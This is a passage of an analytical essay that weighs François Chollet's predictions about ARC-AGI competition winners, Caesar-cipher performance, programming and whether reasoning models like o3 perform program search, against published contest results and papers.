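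This forecast was much closer than the one he gave Patel in 2024. He expected rapid success this time, but it came even sooner than he predicted. His qualification also raises a problem for the benchmark, because ARC Prize had designed the hidden games to resist the kind of targeting he thought would raise scores. Either targeting produced Astra's score and the design did not work as intended, or a general-purpose model learned dozens of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people typically need, less than six months after its predecessors could barely finish a level.

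## Which methods won the open ARC competitions

Laboratories publish little about how they build their models, so a high score by a commercial model is weak evidence about which method produced it. The open ARC competitions are more informative because entrants must publish their code to collect a prize.

In the June 2024 interview with Chollet, Patel mentioned that Ryan Greenblatt and a colleague had spent the previous night trying to get Claude Opus to solve ARC puzzles, partly by having it write Python. They claimed 25% on the public tasks. Patel asked whether program synthesis would simply turn out to be a language model with a code interpreter. Chollet thought a code interpreter was legitimate but expected winning the competitions to take more than that. He predicted that the winners would be the people who managed to "merge the deep learning paradigm and the discrete program search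 paradigm".

He meant the hybrid described in the first section, a discrete search in which a neural network proposes each step. A second network could estimate whether the unfinished program was promising or the search should backtrack.

### Fixed hardware and open code

The 2024 competition ran on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Each entry had under 12 hours to attempt 100 private tasks, or about seven minutes per task. It ran on a single P100, an older Nvidia graphics processor, with no internet access. Chollet and colleagues estimated the computing cost at about $10 per entry.

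A fixed computing budget matters because any search does better with more computing. Chollet and colleagues concluded that a score can no longer be attributed to a method alone, only to a method and its budget together. When every team has the same budget, a large difference in scores is more likely to come from the method, though how well a team implements it also matters. The internet ban also keeps out commercial models, whose training outsiders can't inspect, and prevents the private tasks from leaking.

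The contest rules also bias the results, because they exclude any method that needs a large model. Patel pointed out that leading models in 2024 were about a thousand times bigger than the one Jack Cole used to reach 35%, and that a newer H100 processor was roughly ten times as powerful as a P100. The contests can show which method works best with limited computing power, but a different method might win if much more were allowed.

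All the competitions up to 2024 also used the same 100 private tasks, and the organizers had sent participants about 10,000 scores, each of which revealed a little about the answers. ARC-AGI-2 fixed this by using semi-private tasks for the live leaderboard and a separate private set for the final ranking (*ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, 2026).

These are the main results under contest rules:

| Year and test | Entry | Method | Private score |
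|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, ARC-AGI-1 | icecuber | Search over handcrafted operations | about 20% |
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | MindsAI (no prize, code unpublished) | Test-time training | 55.5% |
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | the ARChitects | Test-time training | 53.5% |
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | Guillermo Barbadillo | Test-time training and program synthesis | 40% |
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | alijs | Search over handcrafted operations | 40% |
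| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | Test-time training, synthetic puzzles | 24.0% |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | the ARChitects | Diffusion language model | 16.5% |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | MindsAI | Test-time training | 12.6% |

### Search over handcrafted operations

The 2020 winner, icecuber, used a larger-scale version of the search method from the first section and solved about 20% of the private tasks. No deep learning entry that year scored above 1%.

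By the end of 2023 the top score had risen only to 33%. MindsAI, Cole's team, held that score and had begun using test-time training on ARC that year. So a neural method was already slightly ahead of search when Chollet made his prediction. Chollet and colleagues write that every leading approach before 2024 relied on discrete program search, but their own account of the history contradicts this.

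Search also kept improving. In 2024 Agnis Liukis, who competed as alijs, scored 40% with brute-force search over a DSL. This was twice icecuber's score and equal to that of the second-placed team.

### Greenblatt's thousands of programs

Greenblatt replaced the handcrafted operations with a language model that could write any Python program. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* he describes a procedure that works roughly like this:

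1. He gives GPT-4o the puzzle as text, along with worked examples of careful step-by-step reasoning.
2. GPT-4o writes about 8,000 Python programs, each a guess at the rule.
3. A computer runs the programs on the example pairs and checks their outputs.
4. GPT-4o revises some of the programs after seeing what they got wrong.
5. The system selects programs by how well they fit the examples and uses them to produce its answers.

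The check in step 3 makes rare successes useful. If only one program in 1,000 is correct, a set of 8,000 will contain about eight correct ones, and the chance of it containing none is about 0.03%. Running the programs on the examples finds the correct ones, which a vote would probably miss. A wrong program can still pass the check if it happens to reproduce all the examples.

According to Redwood Research, Greenblatt spent about six days on the system, including work on the prompts and on better ways to write the grids as text. He reported 50% on the public test set. ARC Prize lists the system at 42% on the public evaluation tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones.

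These figures aren't comparable to the Kaggle scores because Greenblatt entered a separate leaderboard that allowed internet access, commercial models and up to $10,000 of computing, about a thousand times the Kaggle budget. That leaderboard also used the semi-private tasks instead of the fully private ones.

His result is still good evidence that search can help a language model. On the same semi-private tasks, GPT-4o scored 5% when it answered directly, so the whole procedure added 38 percentage points. Jeremy Berman got a similar gain with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 14% to 53.6%. According to ARC Prize, Berman's system tested Python functions on the examples and based new variants on the best ones, generating up to 500 functions per task.

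It is harder to tell how much of these gains came from the search, because the direct runs used one standard prompt and a single attempt, while Greenblatt used better prompts, better grid formats and thousands of attempts. A fair control would give the same model the same prompts and budget but have it guess grids instead of writing programs. Still, a 38-point gain is large enough that checking programs against the examples very probably accounts for part of it.

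Berman later switched from code to instructions in English. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes having Grok 4 write the instructions, with 30 initial candidates and at most ten revisions. The system still proposes, tests and revises, but a computer cannot execute English, so a language model has to carry out the instructions. A failure may therefore mean that the instructions were wrong or that the model misapplied them.

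Greenblatt's system can reasonably be called a hybrid, since a neural network proposes discrete programs and a computer tests them. It differs somewhat from the hybrid Chollet had described, because GPT-4o writes whole programs instead of guiding a search one step at a time. In January 2025 Chollet and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet tried using specialist networks to guide the branching decisions of a program search on ARC, probably because it was technically difficult. They knew of a related attempt by Simon Ouellette, who used a language model to narrow a search within a DSL. His work earned a runner-up paper award but was not among the top scorers.

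### How test-time training won in 2024

The best 2024 entries did not write programs for the puzzles. They predicted the output grid directly, which researchers call transduction, as opposed to induction, where the solver first finds a program and then runs it. The details varied between teams, but the method has three main steps:

1. Before the contest, the team trains a language model on a large number of ARC-like puzzles. One public tool, Re-ARC, can generate unlimited new examples of the 400 public training tasks. Another collection adds 400,000 puzzles.
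2. For each test puzzle, the system adapts the model by test-time training, and the adapted model predicts the missing grid, often producing several candidates.
3. The system chooses which candidates to submit.

The ARChitects, who took first prize in 2024, contributed a good method for the last step, choosing among the candidate answers. As they explain in their account of their 2025 entry, they show the model the same puzzle and candidate in several rotated or recoloured views, then multiply the probabilities it assigns. A correct answer should look right in every view. Suppose one candidate gets a probability of 60% in the original view but 5% and 10% in two others, while another gets 30%, 40% and 30%. The products are 0.003 and 0.036, so the second candidate wins.

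This entry scored 53.5% with a model of 8 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). MindsAI scored 55.5% but declined to publish its code, so it could not claim a prize. The ARChitects also had a version that scored 56.5%, but they submitted it too late to count.

Most of the performance depended on training at test time. Chollet told Patel that without it, Cole's system would score only 1% or 2%. The extra computing on the other leaderboard brought little advantage. Berman's 53.6% there was almost the same as the top Kaggle scores, although the comparison is rough because the two leaderboards used different tasks.

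Chollet and colleagues' account of 2024 would favour the merger prediction. They write that all the top scores, including the ARChitects' 53.5%, came from combining transduction with induction, and that the best entries using only one reached about 40%. But their description of the ARChitects' system lists a language model, augmented data and a way of selecting answers, with nothing that writes or searches for programs. Their description of MindsAI's system doesn't include program synthesis either. If those descriptions are complete, transduction alone reached at least 53.5%.

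Barbadillo's entry is a clearer case of merging because it combined test-time training with program synthesis. It scored 40%, more than 13 points behind the ARChitects and no better than Liukis's search, which used no neural network. But Barbadillo's model had half a billion parameters, a sixteenth as many as the ARChitects' model, so the gap does not show that adding program synthesis was a mistake.

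Researchers had observed since late 2023 that program search and transduction solve noticeably different puzzles, which was a sound reason to expect merging them to help. A paper on this by Li and colleagues won the first paper prize in 2024, although ARC Prize judged papers on the novelty of their ideas, regardless of their scores.

### NVARC and synthetic puzzles in 2025

In 2025 the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, and the top score fell to 24.03%. The winning team, NVARC, consisted of Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget of Nvidia. According to its repository, their system had three parts: a multi-stage pipeline for generating synthetic puzzles, an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 system, and an improved version of the Tiny Recursive Model.

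The last of these is a very small network by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau. It starts with a draft answer and some internal notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times and then revises the answer. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million parameters, and it won the first-place paper prize of 2025. It does not write a program that a person could read or a computer could run separately.

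NVARC's main language model had 4 billion parameters, half as many as the ARChitects' model in 2024, and each task cost about $0.20. NVIDIA announced that NVARC had outperformed far larger and more expensive models. It had outperformed many of them, but Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 31% on the semi-private tasks.

Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training for the top scores of both 2024 and 2025. They also stress NVARC's heavy use of synthetic data, which is in some tension with Chollet's earlier view that training on millions of generated puzzles was cheating. NVARC used fewer puzzles than that and broke no rule, but this was the kind of method he had hoped would not work on ARC, and it helped NVARC win.

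Explicit program search did poorly under the same limits. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* (Trelis) describes about three months of work by two developers who fine-tuned language models to write Python for ARC-AGI-2. They extended SOAR, a system that improves a language model by training it on its own attempts to find programs, and scored 1.67% on the semi-private set, or two tasks out of 120. SOAR won the second paper prize in 2025, and two of the runners-up also used evolutionary program search, but none of the top three scores came from such a system.

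One failed project does not show that the method cannot work on ARC-AGI-2. Small models may write bad programs. If one program in a million is correct, 8,000 attempts have less than a 1% chance of producing one, and a contest machine may not have time for that many. Greenblatt's approach depended on GPT-4o being good enough to write a correct program occasionally.

### AlexNot and the 2026 contest

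The strongest recent evidence for explicit search comes from AlexNot, a system with no neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built it to see how well symbolic methods could do alone. The system searches for the program that best compresses the examples, balancing errors against program length. In the invented task from the first section, a program could reproduce the three outputs by listing every cell, but `turn`, `drop` reproduces them in two steps and also works on a new grid.

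AlexNot finds such programs by evolutionary search, keeping good candidates and varying them. Handwritten pattern-matchers for basic concepts guide the search, a job Chollet wanted a neural network to do.

It solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks (13.33%), using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 per task, less than 1/5,000 of NVARC's. For comparison, icecuber scored 1.6% on the semi-private set. A better symbolic search can evidently solve some puzzles that ARC Prize had selected to defeat simpler searches.

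Case and Danger describe the 13.33% as on par with the top three entries of 2025, the third of which scored 12.64%. But those entries were tested on private tasks. Anyone can study the public tasks while designing a system, so AlexNot might do worse on the private set.

AlexNot is fast enough to leave nearly all the contest time for another solver. Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, and concluded that neural and symbolic methods work better together than apart. They may be right, but the gain over NVARC's 24.03% does not measure AlexNot's contribution. NVARC's score comes from the private set, while live standings use the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Each set has 120 tasks, so the 7.5-point difference is about nine tasks, which could arise by chance. A proper test would run NVARC with and without AlexNot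 on the same tasks and hardware.

Submissions to the 2026 contest close on 2 November, and ARC Prize plans to announce the winners on 4 December. This is also the last year that ARC-AGI-2 will be an official Kaggle competition.

ARC Prize has awarded one interim prize in the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest, for entries up to 30 June. It went to The Duck, a system from the research company Tufa Labs. The Duck uses an open language model with 27 billion parameters, which writes and runs Python to examine the game and choose moves. The models in the second- and third-placed entries chose actions without writing code. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs attributed its gains to better base models and the use of images, and found that handcrafted tools made the system worse. The Duck fits Patel's suggestion of a language model with a code interpreter better than Chollet's picture of a search guided by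 neural networks.

### Scoring the merger prediction

The prediction failed for the two contests completed since Chollet made it. Test-time training produced the top scores in 2024 and 2025, and neither winning system searched for discrete programs, according to Chollet and colleagues. Barbadillo's system combined the two methods and did well, but it did not win.

Test-time training alone does not fit Chollet's prediction. He said the winners would merge deep learning with *discrete* program search, and in the same answer he put Cole's test-time training at one end of a spectrum, handcrafted search at the other, and the solution "somewhere in between". The main defence of the prediction is Chollet's argument that test-time training is itself a form of program synthesis, which would mean that every winner since 2024 merged deep learning with synthesis. But Cole's method was already the best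 on ARC when Chollet made the prediction, so on that definition he was describing the current leader and not predicting anything new.

Chollet spoke of the people who would be winning the competition and making the most progress, which most naturally includes whoever finishes first. "Winning" could also mean reaching the 85% target within the contest rules. Nobody has done that, so on this reading the prediction would be **not yet due**.

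In the same answer, he made a safer forecast that a high-scoring solution would probably need some deep learning. This was **borne out**, since every first-place system in the 2024 and 2025 contests relied on neural networks, while pure search reached at most 40% on ARC-AGI-1.

If a combination like AlexNot and NVARC won in December, it would be the first clear success for the merger prediction in the ARC-AGI-2 contest. The merger would still be looser than the one Chollet described, because two solvers would be working on the same puzzles instead of a neural network guiding the search.

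## Predictions about ciphers and programming

High ARC scores may partly reflect training on ARC-like puzzles, so Chollet's claims about other tasks are a useful check on his thesis. His most precise claim is about the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. In June 2024 he told Patel that language models could solve it for shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but that with an arbitrary number like nine, "it's going to fail". He took this to mean that models had memorized specific cases and lacked the general algorithm. He said that if they could work out the algorithm on the spot, the size of the shift "would not matter at all".

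### Decoding a word at shift 9

Number the letters from a = 0 to z = 25. To decode a letter at shift 9, subtract 9 from its number, and add 26 if the result is negative. The word "puzzle" encodes to "ydiiun", and decoding reverses it:

| Step | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded letter | y | d | i | i | u | n |
| Its number | 24 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 13 |
| Subtract 9 | 15 | −6 | −1 | −1 | 11 | 4 |
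| Add 26 if negative | 15 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 11 | 4 |
| Decoded letter | p | u | z | z | l | e |

Programs for shift 3 and shift 9 differ by a single number, which is why Chollet thought the larger shift made the problem no more complex. That is true for a solver that subtracts, but one that counts back through the alphabet takes nine steps per letter instead of three, so it has more chances to make a mistake. A model that fails at shift 9 may therefore have memorized only the common shifts, or it may count unreliably.

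Shift 13 helps to separate the two explanations, because it should be easy if models rely on memory and the hardest shift if they count. It is very common online, where forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. It also takes the most counting, since a solver can undo any larger shift by counting forwards (shift 25 is one step forward).

### GPT-4 and o1

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested GPT-4 on seven-letter words at all 25 shifts. It scored zero at most shifts when it answered directly, but averaged 32% when the prompt told it to decode one letter at a time. Accuracy generally fell as the amount of counting increased, but it jumped at shift 13. GPT-4 was apparently using both memory and unreliable counting.

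GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how likely the answer was, rising from 26% for strings like "xcbrouw" to 70% for real words such as "mariner". The model was nearly perfect at an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could evidently do the arithmetic for any shift but had trouble applying it to the alphabet.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), an earlier paper by McCoy, Griffiths and three colleagues, describes errors that look more like Chollet's program fetching. When the cipher used a rarer shift, the models' wrong answers differed more from the correct text, and those that differed most were often recognizable sayings or quotations.

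OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, appeared three months after the interview. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared its performance at shift 13 and the much rarer shift 12. Earlier models had done far better at 13, but o1 scored about the same at both when the decoded message was a likely piece of text. With less likely messages it did better at 13, and it used many more reasoning tokens at 12. The likelihood of the message had a larger effect than the shift, with accuracy rising from 47% for the least likely texts to 92% for the most likely. The paper did not test shift 9, but shift 12 is just as arbitrary and takes more counting.

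### The test at shift 9 itself

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, did test the number Chollet had named. In December 2024 they gave GPT-4o 25 English texts and 25 texts made of nonsense words, and always told it the shift:

| GPT-4o's task | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, answer only (encoding and decoding averaged) | 64% | 11% | 4% |
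| English, decoding, free format | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| English, encoding, free format | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Nonsense, decoding, free format | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The first row is almost exactly what Chollet predicted, but the second is not. When GPT-4o could choose its own format, it wrote out the change to each letter before giving the decoded text, and it got two thirds of the English texts right at shift 9. This scoring was strict, because an answer counted only if every letter was correct. A solver that gets each letter right 97% of the time, independently, will decode a 12-letter text perfectly only 69% of the time. For encoding, GPT-4o showed no working even in the free format, and it got none right at shifts 6 and 9.

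The shift made little difference on nonsense words, where the scores amount to 7, 10 and 8 texts out of 25. The advantage of shift 3 was therefore mostly limited to English. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorized some English words along with their encoded forms at that shift, which would support Chollet.

However, GPT-4o could write the general algorithm as code. When Musawi and Lu asked it for a Python function, the code it wrote gave correct answers at every shift. As they point out, it may well have memorized this code, because programs for the Caesar cipher are common online. But a memorized general program is still general, so the model had stored more than specific cases. It was weak at carrying out the procedure itself. It produced lookup tables with every letter matched correctly, yet often gave the wrong text straight afterwards.

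Another result favours Chollet's wider view of these models. Fifty solved examples in the prompt, together covering every letter of the alphabet, barely improved GPT-4o's answers at shifts 6, 9 and 12. A system that learned well from examples in its prompt should have improved more, although the prompt already stated the shift, so the examples added no new information about the rule.

### Reasoning models at all 25 shifts

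The clearest evidence against the prediction comes from *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), which tested models on 25 seven-letter words at each of the 25 shifts. With a simple prompt to reason step by step, OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort scored 98.4%, making 10 mistakes in 625 words. Even if all 10 had been at shift 9, the model would have decoded 15 of the 25 words there. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, seven months after the interview, and it is far behind the leading models of 2026.

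GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 79.5% with the same prompt, so it must have decoded some words correctly for at least 20 of the 25 shifts. A model that had perfectly memorized shifts 1, 3, 5 and 13 but failed at the rest would have scored 16%.

The encoded texts were mostly real or plausible words, which are easier to decode than nonsense. The results also depend on the prompt. When Chen and colleagues told o3-mini to choose a strategy before solving the problem, its score at high reasoning effort fell to 24.6%. They attributed the drop to answers in the wrong format.

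Some reasoning models still did badly. In Musawi and Lu's tests, QwQ-32B encoded only 8% of the English texts correctly at shift 9. When given encoded nonsense, it kept rejecting its own answers because they were not English words, and it reached the token limit without settling on one. DeepSeek-R1 failed in all five attempts to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" at shift 3. Four of its five answers had two neighbouring letters swapped. Shift 3 is the most familiar shift, so these spelling mistakes can't be explained by the shift being rare.

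### Could the models have practised?

A model may decode well at shift 9 because its developers trained it on that shift. *Reasoning Gym* (2025) describes a library that generates unlimited exercises for training reasoning models, including Caesar ciphers at any shift from 1 to 25. A training study, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), lists the cipher among the tasks it took from the library.

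The cipher is also small enough to memorize completely, since 25 shifts of 26 letters give only 650 letter pairs. A model that had learned them all would pass Chollet's test at every shift without having learned the general algorithm. The *Reasoning Gym* paper came out four months after o3-mini, so the library is unlikely to explain that model's score, but OpenAI could have generated similar exercises itself.

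A better test would scramble the alphabet and state the new order in the prompt. Musawi and Lu mention that their benchmark could use an invented alphabet. Twenty-six letters have about 4 × 10²⁶ possible orders, so training could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

Chollet's cipher prediction was **borne out** for models that answer immediately and **failed** for models that write out their working, a distinction he did not make. The difference fits his view that a plain model retrieves more than it computes, but the fix was simpler than he implied, since GPT-4o improved greatly at shift 9 just by writing down each letter. Patel had replied that people have the same limitation, and many would indeed struggle to decode a sentence at shift 9 without pen and paper.

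### The programmer found out on the first day

Patel also asked Chollet when a boss would notice if a remote programmer were a language model. Chollet first suggested sending the employee an ARC puzzle. When Patel asked for something that was part of the job, Chollet eventually answered, "Probably on the first day." He considered software development a good example of work that involves constant novelty. He thought programmers were using models to replace Stack Overflow, a website where they look up answers and copy short pieces of code.

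This prediction is **too vague to score**. Chollet didn't say what tools the model would have, or whether he meant the models of 2024 or any later language model. A boss might also recognize a model by its speed or writing style, which have nothing to do with novelty. A company could test the claim by giving the same day's tasks in a private codebase to a model and a newly hired programmer, then asking experienced reviewers to tell their work apart. The prediction would fail if the reviewers did no better than chance over many such trials.

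Chollet said a model would supply a program "as long as there are many examples" of it on sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. GPT-4o's code for the Caesar cipher fits that description well. When Patel objected that users could change arbitrary details, such as the type of server, Chollet replied that if this were true, "there would be no software engineers today". That doesn't follow, because a model could adapt code to a new server and still be unable to do the rest of an engineer's job, which Chollet described as mainly building mental models of a problem.

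The best counterexample is Greenblatt's ARC system, in which GPT-4o wrote Python programs that solved many unpublished tasks, though it needed thousands of attempts per task. Probably few examples of the complete programs existed online, though their parts were common. Assembling a new program from familiar parts is what Chollet meant by synthesis.

The claim **failed** for short programs, at least as a flat statement about what models can write. This verdict does not cover professional software work, where a programmer may spend days changing a large codebase to meet requirements that nobody has fully written down. A fair test of such work would use private code and problems without close precedents, and independent reviewers would judge whether the changes worked. A company's own figure for how much of its code a model writes would be weaker evidence, because it does not separate new problems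 from routine ones.

### More software engineers by 2029

Chollet's third claim about programming has a deadline of June 2029. Patel asked him to suppose that AI had automated all remote jobs within five years, and Chollet answered that there would then be "more software engineers than there are today, not fewer". He did not say which country he meant or who counts as a software engineer, and a fair comparison would need to use the same definition for 2024 and 2029.

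Even a clear result in 2029 would be weak evidence for or against the program-search thesis. Chollet treated the continued need for engineers as evidence that models can't generalize, but the number of jobs also depends on demand, wages and what else engineers do. If models make software cheaper, companies may order more of it and hire more engineers, however well the models handle new problems. Employment could also fall because models had taken over routine work that requires no new ideas.

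### What memorization can automate

The usefulness of language models at work is weak evidence against Chollet because he had already allowed for it. Patel described a future in which developers record every remote worker's screen, train a model on the recordings and replace the workers with it. He asked whether that would still be memorization. Chollet said it would, and that "with memorization you can automate almost anything" as long as the work is a static distribution, meaning that the range of situations does not change. He had long said that scaling up deep learning would keep producing economic value without leading to general intelligence.

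A company might receive invoices in 40 layouts and need to copy them all into one format. A model trained on every layout could do the whole job and save a great deal of money without facing a new problem. The work would start to test whether the model can adapt only when a supplier introduced a 41st layout. The Caesar cipher is a small example of a static distribution, because no shift would be new to a model trained on all 25.

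Chollet compared intelligence to finding a path across a map in a strategy game, where parts of the map are hidden and others have changed since the player last saw them. A player could memorize every route if the map were complete and permanent, but in real life the map keeps changing, so a memorized route eventually stops working.

Even with this concession, evidence about programming could count against the thesis, because Chollet had also said that programmers deal with novelty all the time. If a model did a programmer's whole job well for months, he would have to accept either that the job was more repetitive than he had claimed or that the model could handle novelty. To find out which, a tester could invent a programming language after the model's training had ended, supply its manual, and set tasks as hard as ones the model already solves in Python. If the model did much worse in the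 new language, and human programmers given the same manual showed no similar drop, that would suggest the model's success in Python depended heavily on familiarity.

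## Whether reasoning models perform program search

In December 2024 Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen. He attributed its success to program search, writing in ARC Prize's announcement that the model's core mechanism "appears to be natural language program search and execution within token space". If he is right, o3 refuted his forecast about scores but confirmed his account of what a successful system has to do. However, OpenAI had published almost nothing about the mechanism, and Chollet said that outsiders could only speculate.

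### Chains of thought as programs

Chollet had long argued that plain language models fetch stored programs but cannot combine them into new ones. He now wrote of this limitation, "The o series of models fixes that."

On his account, the new program is the chain of thought. For the invented task in the first section, a chain might contain the instructions "turn the grid a quarter clockwise, then let every coloured cell fall". These do the same job as `turn`, `drop`, but a language model has to carry them out, as with Berman's English instructions. Chollet supposed that o3 explores many chains for each task while an evaluator model judges which ones are promising. He compared this to the tree search in AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program.

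This is close to the hybrid he had outlined to Patel six months earlier, but he noted two differences. In his hybrid, a computer can run each candidate program, so a program for the invented task either reproduces the three example outputs or fails. A chain of thought is not tested this way, so another model has to estimate how good it is, and the estimate may be wrong on unfamiliar tasks, which are the ones that matter here. He also believed that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled, whereas AlphaZero learned its games on its own.

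### Three meanings of "search"

AlphaZero uses an outside search, in which a separate algorithm decides which possibilities the network explores. For the invented task, a language model might write several first steps, such as "turn the grid", "mirror it" and "recolour the cells", and the evaluator score them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The algorithm mostly develops the steps with the best scores. If a branch turns out badly, the algorithm lowers the scores of the steps that led there and tries another branch. The abandoned branches never appear in the final chain.

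A model can backtrack within a single chain without such an algorithm. It might write, "Mirror the grid and let the cells fall. The bottom row is now 0 5 3, but the example has 5 0 3. Try a turn instead." Here it has proposed a program, tested it against an example and replaced it. The rejected program stays in the chain, and the model has to check its own work.

People also use "search" loosely, for any computation at test time that improves the answer, including test-time training, voting among independent attempts, and working through a sum line by line. Chollet took nearly as broad a view before o3 existed, when he told Patel that Jack Cole's test-time training counted as program synthesis. He praised it for adding "active inference", meaning that the model learns something about the task it is given.

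o3 certainly searched in the loose sense of the word, but so did GPT-4o when it decoded a cipher one letter at a time, and Chollet did not think GPT-4o could synthesize programs. His explanation of o3 is therefore informative only if o3 used an external search procedure or backtracked through candidate programs within its chains of thought.

### How long each sample was

The best public evidence about o3-preview is the token count that ARC Prize published with the scores. Dividing the total by the number of tasks and the number of samples per task gives the average length of a sample:

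| Run | Total tokens | Total samples | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 6 samples per task | 33.5 million | 600 | about 56,000 |
| Semi-private, 1,024 samples per task | 5.7 billion | 102,400 | about 56,000 |
| Public, 6 samples per task | 111 million | 2,400 | about 46,000 |
| Public, 1,024 samples per task | 9.5 billion | 409,600 | about 23,000 |

Chollet said a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens because the model had to search an enormous number of paths. The number of samples explains the total more simply, since 1,024 samples of 56,000 tokens come to 57 million. If the larger run had searched more deeply for each answer, its samples should have been longer than the smaller run's, but they were the same length on the semi-private tasks and half as long on the public ones. That fits Melanie Mitchell's understanding that the system took a vote among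 independent samples, with the extra computing used to generate more of them.

The halving on the public tasks is odd. A tree search could cause it, because branches that share their opening steps each need fewer new tokens, but then the semi-private samples should have shrunk too. ARC Prize's announcement doesn't explain the difference.

The averages also cannot show whether the 56,000 tokens per sample were one long chain or the total for a small tree, including discarded branches. ARC Prize lists 1.3 minutes per task for the smaller semi-private run. A single chain would have to produce about 700 tokens a second to reach 56,000 in that time, which is very fast for a large model and could be a sign of parallel branches. But OpenAI could equally have run many tasks at once and divided the total time by their number.

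Whatever the mechanism was, it did not need a thousand attempts, since the six-sample run already solved most of the puzzles.

The relation between compute and accuracy does not show what mechanism a reasoning model uses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* points out that Ryan Greenblatt's system showed the same logarithmic curve as o1 when he varied the number of programs per task, and that brute-force search produces similar curves. A system that samples, one that searches and one that thinks for longer could all produce the curve OpenAI published.

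### One long chain

OpenAI's employees described something simpler than a tree search. In *o3 oh my*, a roundup of reactions to o3's announcement, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nat McAleese of OpenAI, who called o1 "'just' a LLM trained with reinforcement learning" and said o3 came from scaling up that training. Another employee, Brandon McKinzie, said the prompt for the ARC test was merely a format he thought looked clean. When OpenAI released the later version of o3 in April 2025, its *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* similarly attributed the gains to ten times as much computing, both in reinforcement learning and in reasoning at test time.

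These statements are some evidence, since the speakers knew how the model worked, but they are brief and incomplete. McAleese did not mention the voting that o3-preview apparently used on ARC, so he may have left out other components too. The outsiders quoted in the same roundup disagreed. Amjad Masad guessed that o3 used an AlphaZero-style search, while the researcher davidad said that o1 did no tree search when answering and that nobody knew about o3. Mowshowitz found it equally plausible that Chollet's account was right or that o3 was a better o1.

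Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI had made the fullest case against an outside search a few weeks earlier, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024). He had at first believed that o1 searched at test time, and he set out to show how OpenAI could have built it without such a search. In his account, the model explores during training, when it attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. Given a new problem, the trained model writes a single chain of reasoning, having learned in training when to check its work or change course.

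Lambert had to explain how OpenAI could plot accuracy against test-time compute if nothing controlled the amount of search. He answered that OpenAI could sample many responses to each question, group them by length and plot each group's accuracy. He had also seen hints of the right behaviour in his own work. When his team trained a model on checkable answers for much longer than was useful, it began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain of thought.

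Lambert extended the argument after the o3 result. In a passage that Mitchell quotes in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, he wrote that Chollet's references to tree search were misguided because o1 and o3 could be "just the forward passes from one language model". Mitchell noted that Lambert was speculating too. But Lambert's account needed fewer assumptions than Chollet's, and it fits McAleese's description better.

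### What DeepSeek's models added

A month after o3, the Chinese company DeepSeek published two reasoning models whose workings outsiders could examine. It trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from its plain model V3. For R1 it also used written examples of reasoning, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) compares both with o1 on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks:

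| System | Average tokens per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 11,000 | 14% |
| R1 | 6,000 | 15.8% |
| o1, low effort | 7,000 | 20.5% |
| o1, medium effort | 13,000 | 31% |
| o1, high effort | 22,000 | 35% |

ARC Prize classifies all of these as doing no search, and o3-preview as doing "search + sampling". It acknowledged that the label for o3-preview was speculative because of OpenAI's secrecy.

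R1-Zero used no reasoning written by people, which Chollet believed such models depend on. It still scored about the same as R1, and ARC Prize found its chains of thought coherent. ARC Prize concluded that human labelling is unnecessary wherever a computer can check the answers, though it still thought labelling helped models reason about a wider range of subjects. In a passage that Lambert quotes from before o3 existed, someone at OpenAI recalls discovering that a model trained to develop its own chains of thought could outperform one trained on human examples. So one of the two differences Chollet saw between o3 and his own proposal may never have existed, and within six weeks of o3's announcement it was clear that a reasoning model could do without human examples.

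DeepSeek had also tried the kind of search that Chollet attributed to o3. In its paper on R1, the company lists Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero used, among its unsuccessful attempts. Text offers far more possible continuations at each step than a chess position does, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a model that could reliably score unfinished reasoning. The company said that tree search could still improve answers at test time if a good scoring model was available, but it could not use the search to make the model itself keep improving. R1 shows that a laboratory could build a competitive reasoning model without tree search, but it does not show that OpenAI built o3 that way.

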